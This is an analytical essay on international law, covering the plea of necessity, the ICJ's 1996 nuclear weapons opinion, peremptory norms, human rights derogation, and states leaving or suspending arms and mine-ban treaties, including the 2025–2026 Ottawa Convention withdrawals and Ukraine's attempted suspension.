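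The tribunals also disagreed about who must prove whether the state contributed to the crisis, so they could reach different results on the same facts. Every national economy reflects its government's policies, so a state that must prove it did not contribute to a financial crisis will almost always lose, but it has a real chance if the investor must prove that the state did contribute.

In 2007 a third tribunal, in a case brought by Sempra Energy, rejected Argentina's plea partly because the crisis had not threatened the state's very existence and independence. This is hard to reconcile with the Danube judgment, in which the Court expressly declined to limit essential interests to the state's existence. *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* (Reinisch, 2006) had already called the disagreement between CMS and LG&E an unnecessary split.

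### Separating the treaty clause from the defence

Argentina asked an ICSID committee to annul the CMS award. As Quimbee's *CMS Gas Transmission Co. v. Argentine Republic* explains, the award rested on the premise that necessity meant the same in Article XI as in customary law. The committee rejected that premise in September 2007. A measure covered by Article XI is not a breach, so a tribunal considers the excuse in Article 25 only if Article XI does not apply. Article 25 also has conditions that Article XI does not mention, concerning the state's own contribution to the crisis and the interests of the other state.

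The committee considered this a serious error of law, but it could not annul an award for legal error alone, so Argentina still owed the damages. In 2010 a different committee annulled the Sempra award because the tribunal had not applied Article XI at all.

In September 2008 the tribunal in *Continental Casualty*, a claim by an American insurer, took the separation further. It drew on WTO rulings on the GATT's general exceptions to interpret "necessary" in Article XI. It asked whether each measure had contributed materially to ending the crisis and whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative that would have done as well. Most of the measures passed. The insurer received about $2.8 million, a small part of its claim, for Argentina's treatment of some government securities after the worst of the crisis.

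The committee's reading of the CMS award is more convincing. Argentina and the United States already had the customary defence, so a clause that repeated it would have added nothing. Leaving "essential security interests" undefined does not show that the parties wanted every condition of a different rule, though a defender of the CMS award could argue, as the Sempra tribunal did to justify using Article 25, that the tribunals had to find a meaning somewhere. States that want a lower threshold than necessity can therefore write one into a treaty, but they should define its terms if they want tribunals to apply it.

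### What the state still owes

Under Article 27, the duty to perform returns gradually, "to the extent" that the peril recedes. A grain exporter that recovers half its harvest may have to resume some of its sales before it can resume them all. Any compensation covers only material loss, which is narrower than the full reparation due for an unlawful act.

Hungary told the Court that it would owe its partner compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded. The tribunals in the Argentine cases disagreed about compensation. The CMS tribunal thought that one party's investors should not bear the whole cost of protecting the other party's essential interests, and that it would have to set the compensation itself if the parties did not agree on it. The LG&E tribunal made the investors bear their losses from the period of necessity. According to the United Nations collection, the Sempra tribunal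 thought that Article 27 does not rule out compensation for losses during the emergency itself.

Part of this disagreement comes from whether the state relies on a treaty exception or pleads necessity. Under a treaty exception there is no breach, so the case for compensation is weaker than when a state breaches the treaty and pleads necessity as an excuse. When a state does plead necessity, the CMS tribunal's reasoning is persuasive, because the partner caused none of the danger. Even a failed plea can affect the amount owed. The CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's defence but held that it should take the crisis into account when calculating damages.

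### Should international law have this defence at all?

The legal scholar Robert Sloane doubts in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* that Article 25 reflects customary law. In the Danube case, the Court called necessity a customary rule, but it cited only the Commission's draft and did not survey what states had done. The Commission then cited the Court in support of its final text, and in 2004 the Court applied that text, again without analysis. The Commission itself summarized the precedents by saying that tribunals had accepted the plea "in principle, or at least not rejected" it.

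The same jurists also took part in several of these stages. James Crawford was counsel for Hungary in the Danube case, led the Commission's work on the final articles and later sat on the CMS annulment committee. The decisions confirming Article 25 are therefore less independent of one another than they look, though there is nothing improper in this.

Sloane also has a practical objection. Domestic legal systems can allow a defence of necessity because courts and legislatures control its use, but international law has few reliable equivalents. He accepts necessity in fields such as trade law, which define it clearly and have institutions to enforce it. A general defence added to these rules could give a state "two bites at the apple", because a state that failed under the treaty's own exception could then try Article 25. He wants decision-makers to weigh the competing interests and values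 openly, guided by human dignity and welfare rather than the old idea that a state has a natural right to preserve itself.

Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, defends the doctrine as a "safety valve", without which states would have to perform their obligations whatever the consequences and the law might break down. Manton argues that necessity is better established than its critics recognise, that customary law both supports and limits it, and that the fear of abuse is unfounded. To establish the custom, he looks beyond the Danube judgment to older arbitrations and to what governments said about the Commission's drafts in the General Assembly's legal committee, in 1980 and again from 1999 to 2001. Sloane found this kind of evidence missing from the Court's reasoning.

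Manton has the better position today on whether the defence exists. Hungary and Slovakia agreed on its conditions in 1997, as did the parties in the CMS and Sempra cases. It is hard to dismiss the rule as the Commission's invention when states keep invoking it against each other and their opponents dispute only how it applies, even if litigants often accept a convenient text, as Sloane could reply.

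The risk of abuse is harder to judge. Tribunals have usually been strict, and the Danube case shows that even a sympathetic cause can fail on three grounds. But most claims of necessity never reach a tribunal. No tribunal ruled on the *Torrey Canyon* or on Canada's seizure of the *Estai*, and a state that expects no ruling can exaggerate its case with little risk. Sloane's alternative, an open weighing of values, would probably make this worse, because it gives other governments much less to check than the existing tests of whether a state ignored a less drastic remedy or caused its own emergency.

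Article 25 partly addresses his worry about a second attempt. Necessity is normally harder to establish than a treaty exception, so a state that fails under the exception will usually fail again. But the exception may be narrower in some respects. Suppose the grain treaty lets an exporter stop sales only in wartime, and a crop disease threatens famine in peacetime. The exporter could argue that the parties never considered disease, so it can still plead necessity. Its neighbours could argue that by listing only war, the parties implicitly excluded every other emergency, even under the customary defence. In 2004 the Court raised a similar question about human rights and humanitarian treaties that contain their own emergency provisions, but did not decide it.

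## Are there obligations that even a threat to survival cannot override?

A state can never invoke necessity under Article 25 to excuse breaching a peremptory norm, however grave the peril. It is less clear whether other obligations still bind a state whose existence is in danger. The International Court of Justice came closest to answering this in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

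In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court's advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (July 1996), doesn't bind states, but it remains the Court's fullest discussion of what a state may do to survive.

The fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice (1996) found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively bans them as such. Their legality therefore depended on the rules for weapons in general, above all humanitarian law, the part of the laws of war that protects people. The Court identified two main principles. States must never attack civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and they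 must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" and held that they bind every state, whether or not it has joined the treaties that contain them.

Some governments argued that a nuclear attack could comply with these rules. Britain gave the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The Court observed that none of these governments had specified exactly when such an attack would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. It thought the use of nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but it lacked a sufficient basis to be certain that every possible use would be unlawful.

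The Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether their threat or use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake.

The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui decided the matter with his casting vote. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which summarizes the opinion and the judges' individual statements, shows that the seven opponents disagreed with each other. Judges Koroma and Weeramantry thought any use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful, while Vice-President Schwebel and Judge Guillaume thought some uses could be lawful in extreme cases. Judge Oda thought the Court should have refused to give an opinion.

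### Does survival stand above the law?

Guillaume argued that no rule can take away a state's natural right of self-defence, and that a state may therefore use nuclear weapons if they are its last means of survival. He thought the Court had implicitly accepted this, because if the law gives states no guidance, they may act as they see fit.

Judge Fleischhauer, who voted with the majority, considered humanitarian law and the right of self-defence equal in rank, so he thought a total ban on nuclear weapons would wrongly put humanitarian law first. He would have allowed their use as a last resort against an attack that threatened a state's existence, but only if it was proportionate, which left an "extremely narrow" margin. His position resembles Michael Walzer's supreme emergency, except that he considered such use lawful, whereas Walzer holds that leaders who act in a supreme emergency still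 commit a wrong and bear the guilt for it.

Bedjaoui denied that the opinion left the way open to lawful use. He said the Court had only recorded a legal uncertainty, and that a state fighting for its survival still could not exempt itself from the "intransgressible" rules. Judge Ranjeva, also in the majority, pointed out that humanitarian law applies to victims and aggressors alike, and he thought this explained why the Court had not accepted an exception for survival.

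Bedjaoui's reading fits the text better. The Court said it could not decide, which is different from deciding that survival prevails. The judges also found unanimously that any threat or use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with humanitarian law, and they made no exception for survival. Guillaume's argument from silence fails because the Court found that humanitarian law applied and was unsure whether every possible use would break it. A state's desperation does not resolve that doubt, because a bomb dropped on a fleet kills the same number of civilians whether or not the attacking state was about to fall.

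The Court also conflated whether a state may fight, which the law of self-defence governs, with how it may fight, which humanitarian law governs. Lawyers normally separate these questions. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary on state responsibility that self-defence can justify not meeting some other obligations, but does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law. For example, a state under attack might stop honouring a transit agreement with the attacker, but it must still spare the attacker's civilians.

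Guillaume may nevertheless have been right about the opinion's practical effect. Koroma objected that it let states that might use nuclear weapons judge for themselves whether doing so was lawful. Schwebel complained that on "the supreme issue" of the age the Court had found that it had no opinion, and Higgins thought it both unnecessary and legally wrong to leave the question open. Koroma's objection is the most serious for the view that national interest takes priority once a threat passes a certain threshold. The Court did not rule against using nuclear weapons when a government believes its country is about to be destroyed, so leaving the question open works much like an exception that each state can apply by its own judgment.

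### Peremptory norms

Under international law, no danger can justify certain acts. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) lists eight norms that the Commission had previously recognised as peremptory. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. The other two are the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination.

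The other general defences in the law of state responsibility cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm either, even if the other side broke the same norm first. For example, a state cannot justify genocide as a response to genocide. In *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), an investment tribunal relied on this rule when it refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for racial discrimination, although it did not call the ban on racial discrimination peremptory.

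Every state has a legal interest in these norms, so a state can bring a claim over a breach that did not injure it. In 2022 the International Court of Justice confirmed that The Gambia could sue Myanmar over alleged genocide, although The Gambia was not specially affected. A state in this position can demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer compensate the victims, but cannot claim damages for itself. Other states must also cooperate, by lawful means, to end any serious breach.

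Some peremptory norms are well established, but the limits of the category are uncertain. A norm becomes peremptory when "a very large and representative majority of States" accepts that it allows no departure, and it then binds even a state that objected from the start. But the International Law Commission compiled its list from its own earlier work without applying this test to each entry. Governments have also been careful not to endorse the list. In a draft resolution, the UN General Assembly (2023) took note of the Commission's conclusions and of the range of comments on them. Few people would dispute the entry for genocide. Which humanitarian rules count as "basic" is less clear, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether any of them were peremptory, because the General Assembly had not asked.

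### Rules written for emergencies

The laws of war have much the same effect whether or not they are peremptory, because states wrote them for extreme situations. According to the Commission's 2001 commentary, the purpose of such a rule excludes a plea of necessity even if the rule doesn't mention necessity.

The drafters also allowed for military need when they wrote the rules. A commander may attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A government that pleads necessity to exceed this limit is invoking a need that the rule already takes into account.

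*Defences to State Responsibility in International Humanitarian Law* (2022) examines the six general defences and treats force majeure as a special case. Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, such as when a flood cuts off a prison camp's food. Unlike a state that pleads necessity, the camp's authorities have not chosen to break the rule.

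Someone who favours thresholds will reply that no government will let its country perish to comply with a treaty, so rules without exceptions do not really bind. A partial answer is the Court's observation that, by 1996, no state had ever used the exit clauses in the main humanitarian treaties. Governments evidently did not find the rules intolerable. But a state can stay in a treaty and break it, so this is better evidence that governments accept these rules in principle than that they would respect them in an extreme emergency.

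### Derogation

Human rights treaties that allow derogation let states suspend some obligations in a severe enough emergency, but not others. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both require a threat to the life of the nation. Both allow only measures that the situation strictly requires and that respect the state's other international obligations. According to a factsheet from the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, a state must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what measures it has taken, why it took them, and when they have ended.

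Neither the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment, whatever the emergency. States cannot suspend the right to life under either treaty, although the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also forbids suspending several other rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A government facing a grave enough threat may still detain people whom it could not normally detain.

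The case of *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) involved both kinds of right. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain wanted to deport foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism. Some of them risked torture in their own countries, and the Strasbourg court had ruled in *Chahal* (1996) that no danger to national security could justify sending a person to face torture. The British government complied with that ruling and suspended part of the right to liberty instead. A 2001 Act allowed it to detain these suspects without charge for as long as it could not deport them. The law would expire after five years, and Parliament had to renew it annually.

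The courts first had to decide whether there was an emergency. Thienel's commentary on the case notes that the Strasbourg court has traditionally given governments wide discretion on this question. In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, eight of the nine judges accepted that an emergency existed. Only Lord Hoffmann disagreed, because he thought terrorist violence, however serious, did not threaten the nation's institutions or its existence as a community. The Strasbourg court sided with the majority and held that a state need not wait for disaster before acting. That standard is much lower than the near-certainty the International Court of Justice required in the Danube case, where the peril Hungary claimed was distant.

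The detention scheme itself failed because it applied only to foreigners. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* records that in 2003 the Newton Committee, which Parliament had set up to review the law, found that nearly half the people of interest to the authorities over suspected international terrorism were British. The government replied that detaining British citizens in this way would be "a very grave step" and hard to justify. But if it could manage the danger from British suspects without indefinite detention, it was hard to see why the situation strictly required indefinite detention for foreigners who posed the same danger. The court found the scheme disproportionate and discriminatory. Law and Pluralism's *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, an entry in an Italian university's case database, summarises the ruling as finding a breach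 of the right to liberty.

The emergency still reduced the compensation Britain had to pay. According to ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009), the court awarded much less than usual because the government had a duty to protect the population from terrorist violence and had devised the scheme in good faith.

A court can defer to a government about the danger and still examine closely what the government does about it. This seems sensible, since the government usually knows more about the threat, while anyone can ask why a measure covers some suspects and not others. The deference also has limits. In *Dareskizb v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that mass protests after an election, although sometimes violent, did not threaten the life of the nation.

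Close review matters because emergency powers tend to spread. *Article 15*, the European Court of Human Rights' running guide to derogation cases, includes a 2024 case in which France had declared a state of emergency after terrorist attacks, then used the resulting powers to confine people it suspected of planning violence at a climate summit. In another 2024 case, the court found that Türkiye's treatment of a person with diplomatic immunity was inconsistent with its other international obligations, so the derogation did not cover it.

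### When a breach endangers everyone

Human rights treaties mainly protect people under the power of the state that suspends the rights, but some duties protect people everywhere. For example, a treaty might ban experiments that make deadly viruses more contagious, open laboratories to inspectors and require states to report accidents. If a party that was losing a war resumed the experiments to build a weapon of last resort, a leak could start a pandemic that reaches any country.

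Guillaume's principle undermines itself here, because if every state has a fundamental right to survive, so do the states that the pandemic might ruin, most of which have no part in the war. Several judges made similar points in 1996. Bedjaoui thought it rash to rank one state's survival above humanity's. Weeramantry argued that no credible legal system could permit an act capable of destroying the civilisation to which it belonged, and said a rule permitting such an act belonged in a suicide club. Even Schwebel, who defended nuclear deterrence, said it could not be lawful to use nuclear weapons in a way that could kill many millions and make much of the earth uninhabitable.

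This agreement between judges who disagreed about almost everything else is the best authority for saying that one nation's survival cannot justify a catastrophe for all. But they were discussing the use of weapons on an enormous scale. The laboratory creates only a chance of catastrophe, perhaps a small one, and the judges did not say how large that chance must be for the same conclusion to apply.

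The Court left the question open, which works badly for a duty like this. Each party accepts limits on its own laboratories because it expects the others to do the same. If nobody knows whether the ban would hold in a desperate war, each party has a reason to prepare in case it doesn't.

A peremptory norm would settle the matter, but none of the eight on the Commission's list clearly covers accidental risks to the whole world. The nearest precedent is a 1976 draft in which the Commission referred to bans on massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as peremptory. The 2022 list omits these bans, though it is not exhaustive. A duty can also be owed to all states without being peremptory. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the duty to protect the environment of the high seas is owed to all states. Any party might then complain of a breach, but the state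 responsible could still plead necessity. The plea would probably fail, because Article 25 excludes it for acts that seriously impair an essential interest of the international community. But that condition requires an assessment after the event, while a peremptory norm rules out the plea in advance.

Derogation offers a better model for drafting such a treaty. The parties could rule out any suspension of the ban on the experiments but let a state at war suspend lesser duties, such as routine paperwork, for a limited time and with notice. The usual test concerns danger to the nation that invokes it, so they would need to add danger to people abroad. They would also need much faster review, because a court can compensate a former detainee years later but cannot reverse the release of a virus. The Strasbourg court ruled on Britain's detention scheme more than seven years after Parliament passed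 it and almost four years after it ended.

Inspections would be the hardest duty to classify. They look like a lesser duty, and a government at war has good reasons to keep foreigners out of its laboratories, but without inspections nobody could tell whether the ban still held. The Human Rights Committee faced a similar problem with access to courts, which is not on the Covenant's list of rights that no emergency can suspend. It concluded that states must still preserve the judicial safeguards that protect the listed rights. By the same reasoning, a state could suspend on-site inspections only if another check, such as remote monitoring, would still reveal a forbidden experiment.

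## When may a state leave an agreement because its security has changed?

A government that can neither suspend a duty nor excuse a breach may still be able to leave the treaty. In arms control, it usually does so under a supreme-interests clause. The best-known is in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".

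The formula goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which let a party leave on three months' notice without giving reasons. Later drafters added a duty to state what the extraordinary events were. That duty appears in the NPT, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The table compares these three treaties with the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines and has a different kind of exit clause.

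| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | What the notice must contain | If the state is at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | The events that the state regards as having jeopardised its supreme interests | No special rule |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | The other party | The same | No special rule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | All other parties, the Executive Council of the treaty's own organisation, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | The same | No special rule |
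| Ottawa Convention | Six months | All other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | A full explanation of the state's reasons | Withdrawal has no effect until the war ends |

Under a supreme-interests clause, a state may withdraw if it "decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. It reports the events it "regards" as the cause, but no other party has to agree. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, so a state could not properly leave the NPT over a fishing dispute, but none of these clauses requires a court to decide whether the events are related.

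The notice period probably restrains governments more than the test does. It gives the other parties time to bargain and the Security Council time to act under its own powers, which apply whether or not the withdrawal is lawful.

### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea has invoked Article X twice. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect two sites that North Korea had kept closed. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. Further talks led to a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

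North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States collapsed in late 2002. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, citing American hostility and a critical IAEA resolution. It argued that one day's notice was enough because it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993.

Other governments disputed this calculation. Article X has no provision for pausing a notice, so a state that calls off its withdrawal arguably has to start again. If so, the 2003 announcement could have taken effect in April at the earliest, and only if it counted as a proper notice. The parties have never jointly decided whether North Korea is still a member. At a 2003 meeting, the chairman held the country's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded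 that it retract its announcement and return to the treaty, which it has not done.

### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The United States notified Russia on 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The formal notice referred to states and groups that had acquired, or were seeking, weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles.

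This threat would not have supported a plea of necessity, because it was a forecast that other countries might one day be able to strike the United States. The supreme-interests clause, however, let the American government withdraw on its own judgement, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

At first the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seemed to do little harm. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and the American president signed a new treaty cutting their countries' deployed warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the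 later arms competition the withdrawal caused.

### Iran in 2026

No state appears to have invoked a supreme-interests clause in 2025 or 2026, though Iran has openly considered it. Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities on 28 February 2026. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that parliament was debating leaving the treaty in November. On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran remained a party and had not decided whether to leave, according to *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026), a Chinese-language report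 from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

If Iran did give notice, it could easily connect its reasons to the treaty's subject, since its attackers want to stop its nuclear programme. Article X also lets a state leave in the middle of a war. But Iran would have to give three months' notice, so its enemies would know when its legal duty would end and have a reason to attack before then. Iran may therefore gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving, as North Korea did in 1993.

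A lawful exit would not by itself justify building a bomb. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) finds most arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons badly flawed and considers self-defence and supreme emergency the most convincing. Even then, Bass would require a state to face a radical enemy whose victory would destroy liberal norms, and to have exhausted all reasonable diplomatic and conventional military options. The state would also have to answer to its own people, refrain from nuclear blackmail and work to resolve its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. Article X includes none of these conditions, so a government can withdraw lawfully while falling far short of Bass's moral standard. Rezaei said that Iran still honoured a religious decree against developing atomic weapons, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future".

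### Fundamental change of circumstances

A state whose treaty has no suitable exit clause can try Article 62 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention. It must show that:

1. circumstances have changed fundamentally since the parties made the treaty;
2. the parties did not foresee the change;
3. the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent; and
4. the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

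Even then, a state cannot use Article 62 to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or to leave any treaty because of a change that its own breach caused.

The fourth condition is especially hard to meet. Suppose the grain exporter had promised to deliver a fixed tonnage every year for thirty years. If the world price doubled, keeping the promise would cost more, but the task would be the same. If the sea flooded nine-tenths of the country's farmland, delivering that tonnage might become a radically different task.

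No international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Vienna Convention came into force in 1980, according to the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb in *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), a post on Articles of War, a West Point blog about the law of war. In the Danube case, Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice thought that the political and economic changes were too loosely connected with the treaty's purpose and that the new knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

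The argument from changed circumstances has come closest to success in the *Racke* case of 1998. The European Community had suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there in 1991, and a wine importer challenged the resulting higher duties. The European Court of Justice upheld the suspension, but it was reviewing a decision by the Community's own Council and asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error.

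### Five of Russia's neighbours leave the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention forbids its parties to use, develop, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. It had 166 parties in mid-2025, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. Before 2025, only Eritrea had announced that it would leave. It did so in July 2023 and had reversed the decision by October.

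On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban treaty. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that the ministers said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in the summer.

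In its withdrawal notice, *Estonia* (2025), the Estonian government describes Russia's aggression as an "existential threat" to neighbouring states and its own withdrawal as a limited and proportionate response. In *Latvia* (2025), the Latvian government argues that regional security has changed fundamentally and that no alternative can replace what mines add to its defences. Finland's notice, *Finland* (2025), is a single paragraph that does not mention Russia. Poland told the Security Council, in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, that staying in the treaty would put it at a "grave disadvantage" because a hostile state could exploit Poland's restraint.

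| State | Date of notice | Left the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

None of the five had to show that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. The original draft of the exit clause, Article 20, included that test, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses, but the negotiators dropped it and required a state only to explain its reasons. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, recounts this in *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (Articles of War, 2025), drawing on a commentary by the legal scholar Stuart Casey-Maslen. In Casey-Maslen's view, the reasons need not even be "well founded or objectively reasonable".

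The stricter wording would probably have changed little, except that Finland would have had to write a longer notice. Each government would still have judged for itself whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and one that already speaks of an existential threat could easily say they were.

The other parties expressed "regret" at their annual meeting in December 2025. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the five departures are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Watts thinks the law worked as intended, because states consented to these limits under particular conditions and kept the right to reconsider. He is right about the law, since Article 20 gives every party the right to withdraw. Whether the five states were wise to do so depends on what the mines can do.

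### Are the mines worth having?

The military case for mines is that they slow an attacker and steer its troops towards places where the defender can fire on them. Delval and Rogers of the ICDS, a defence research centre in Tallinn, describe in *Legality and Reality* how Russia built a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields, before Ukraine's offensive in summer 2023. The line played a significant part in stopping that offensive. The Baltic states are building their own defensive belt and plan to lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting starts.

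This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ICDS account of tactics covers mines of every kind. The Ottawa Convention never banned anti-vehicle mines, so the five states could have laid those without leaving. The military case for leaving therefore depends on how much anti-personnel mines add. Watts cites a 1996 International Committee of the Red Cross study, updated in 2004, that found no evidence that they were indispensable or of high military value. The study and its update predate the war in Ukraine, where Russia has repeatedly sent infantry against thinly held trenches, the situation in which such mines should help most. Estonia's own notice rests on "the assumption" that they could play a considerable role.

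Campaigners against leaving argue that a child can set off a mine just as a soldier can, and that mines remain dangerous long after a war. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that Finnish and Polish authorities still receive requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War. Some modern mines destroy themselves after a set time, but the mechanism can fail. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* observes that the people most at risk live near the minefields and are often citizens of the state that laid them.

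Mines would probably help a small country hold off a much larger army, and its government may reasonably accept some risk to its own people in exchange. But none of the published explanations estimates the benefit or the risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange is worthwhile. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the convention.

On the day it left the landmine ban treaty, Poland announced that it would use mines to defend its eastern border, according to Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border*. Finland and Lithuania plan to make mines, and in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, loosened the limits on American forces' use of them. But the treaty has not collapsed, and Lebanon joined it on 1 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling,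 Production and Transfer*.

### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine belongs to the Ottawa Convention too, but it could not withdraw with legal effect during its war with Russia. Under Article 20(3), if a state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal "shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict". President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree proposing withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but parliament then voted to suspend the convention for Ukraine until Russian aggression stops completely, with 299 votes in favour, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention*. The notice to the United Nations, published as *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article.

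The Ukrainian law itself relies on Article 62. According to the draft, Ukraine joined in reliance on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had undertaken not to use force against it (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"*, 2025). On this reasoning, Ukraine did not foresee a war with Russia, and the invasion removed an essential basis of its consent. The foreign ministry added that Russia's mass use of mines had given it an "asymmetric advantage" (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

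Critics answer that the convention's drafters foresaw war. Article 1 prohibits mines "under any circumstances", and Article 20(3) is meant to stop a party from leaving once fighting has begun. Duncan Hollis argues in Articles of War's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* that these provisions make a claim of changed circumstances hard to sustain, and that the words "never under any circumstances" appear to rule out a plea of necessity as well. He also points out that the exit clause applies whether or not the enemy is a party to the convention.

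Kolb is less certain. He notes that Article 62 excludes only changes the parties actually foresaw, and they may not have foreseen a war of aggression by a non-party that uses the weapon freely. Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not face such an imbalance.

Hollis has the stronger argument. Russia was already outside the convention when Ukraine ratified it in 2005, so the possible imbalance was foreseeable, even if the invasion was not. The fourth condition is also an obstacle, because the war has made Ukraine's promise not to use anti-personnel mines far harder to keep but has not changed what it requires. The war has instead altered the duty to destroy old stockpiles, because some of them are in territory that Russia occupies. Ukraine has a good excuse for failing to destroy those, but not for laying new mines.

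Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also argue that Article 62 does not apply in wartime at all, because under Article 73 the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. This leaves the effect of war on treaties to other rules, which undermines a notice that relies on the Convention, but customary law might still help Ukraine.

A simpler objection concerns procedure. Ukraine skipped the Vienna Convention's usual three-month wait and announced its suspension of the Ottawa Convention after the fact. Switzerland and a few other states formally objected, and Switzerland declared that the announcement had no legal effect. At the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the parties affirmed that the Ottawa Convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to engage with them.

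The ruling has not kept mines out of the war. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines since 2022 and received more from the United States in 2024, in violation of the treaty. Ukraine said in 2024 that it was complying fully and was investigating the alleged uses. The other parties preserved their right to call such use a breach and to hold Ukraine to its duty to clear the mines afterwards.

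### A lock that closes when the threat is greatest

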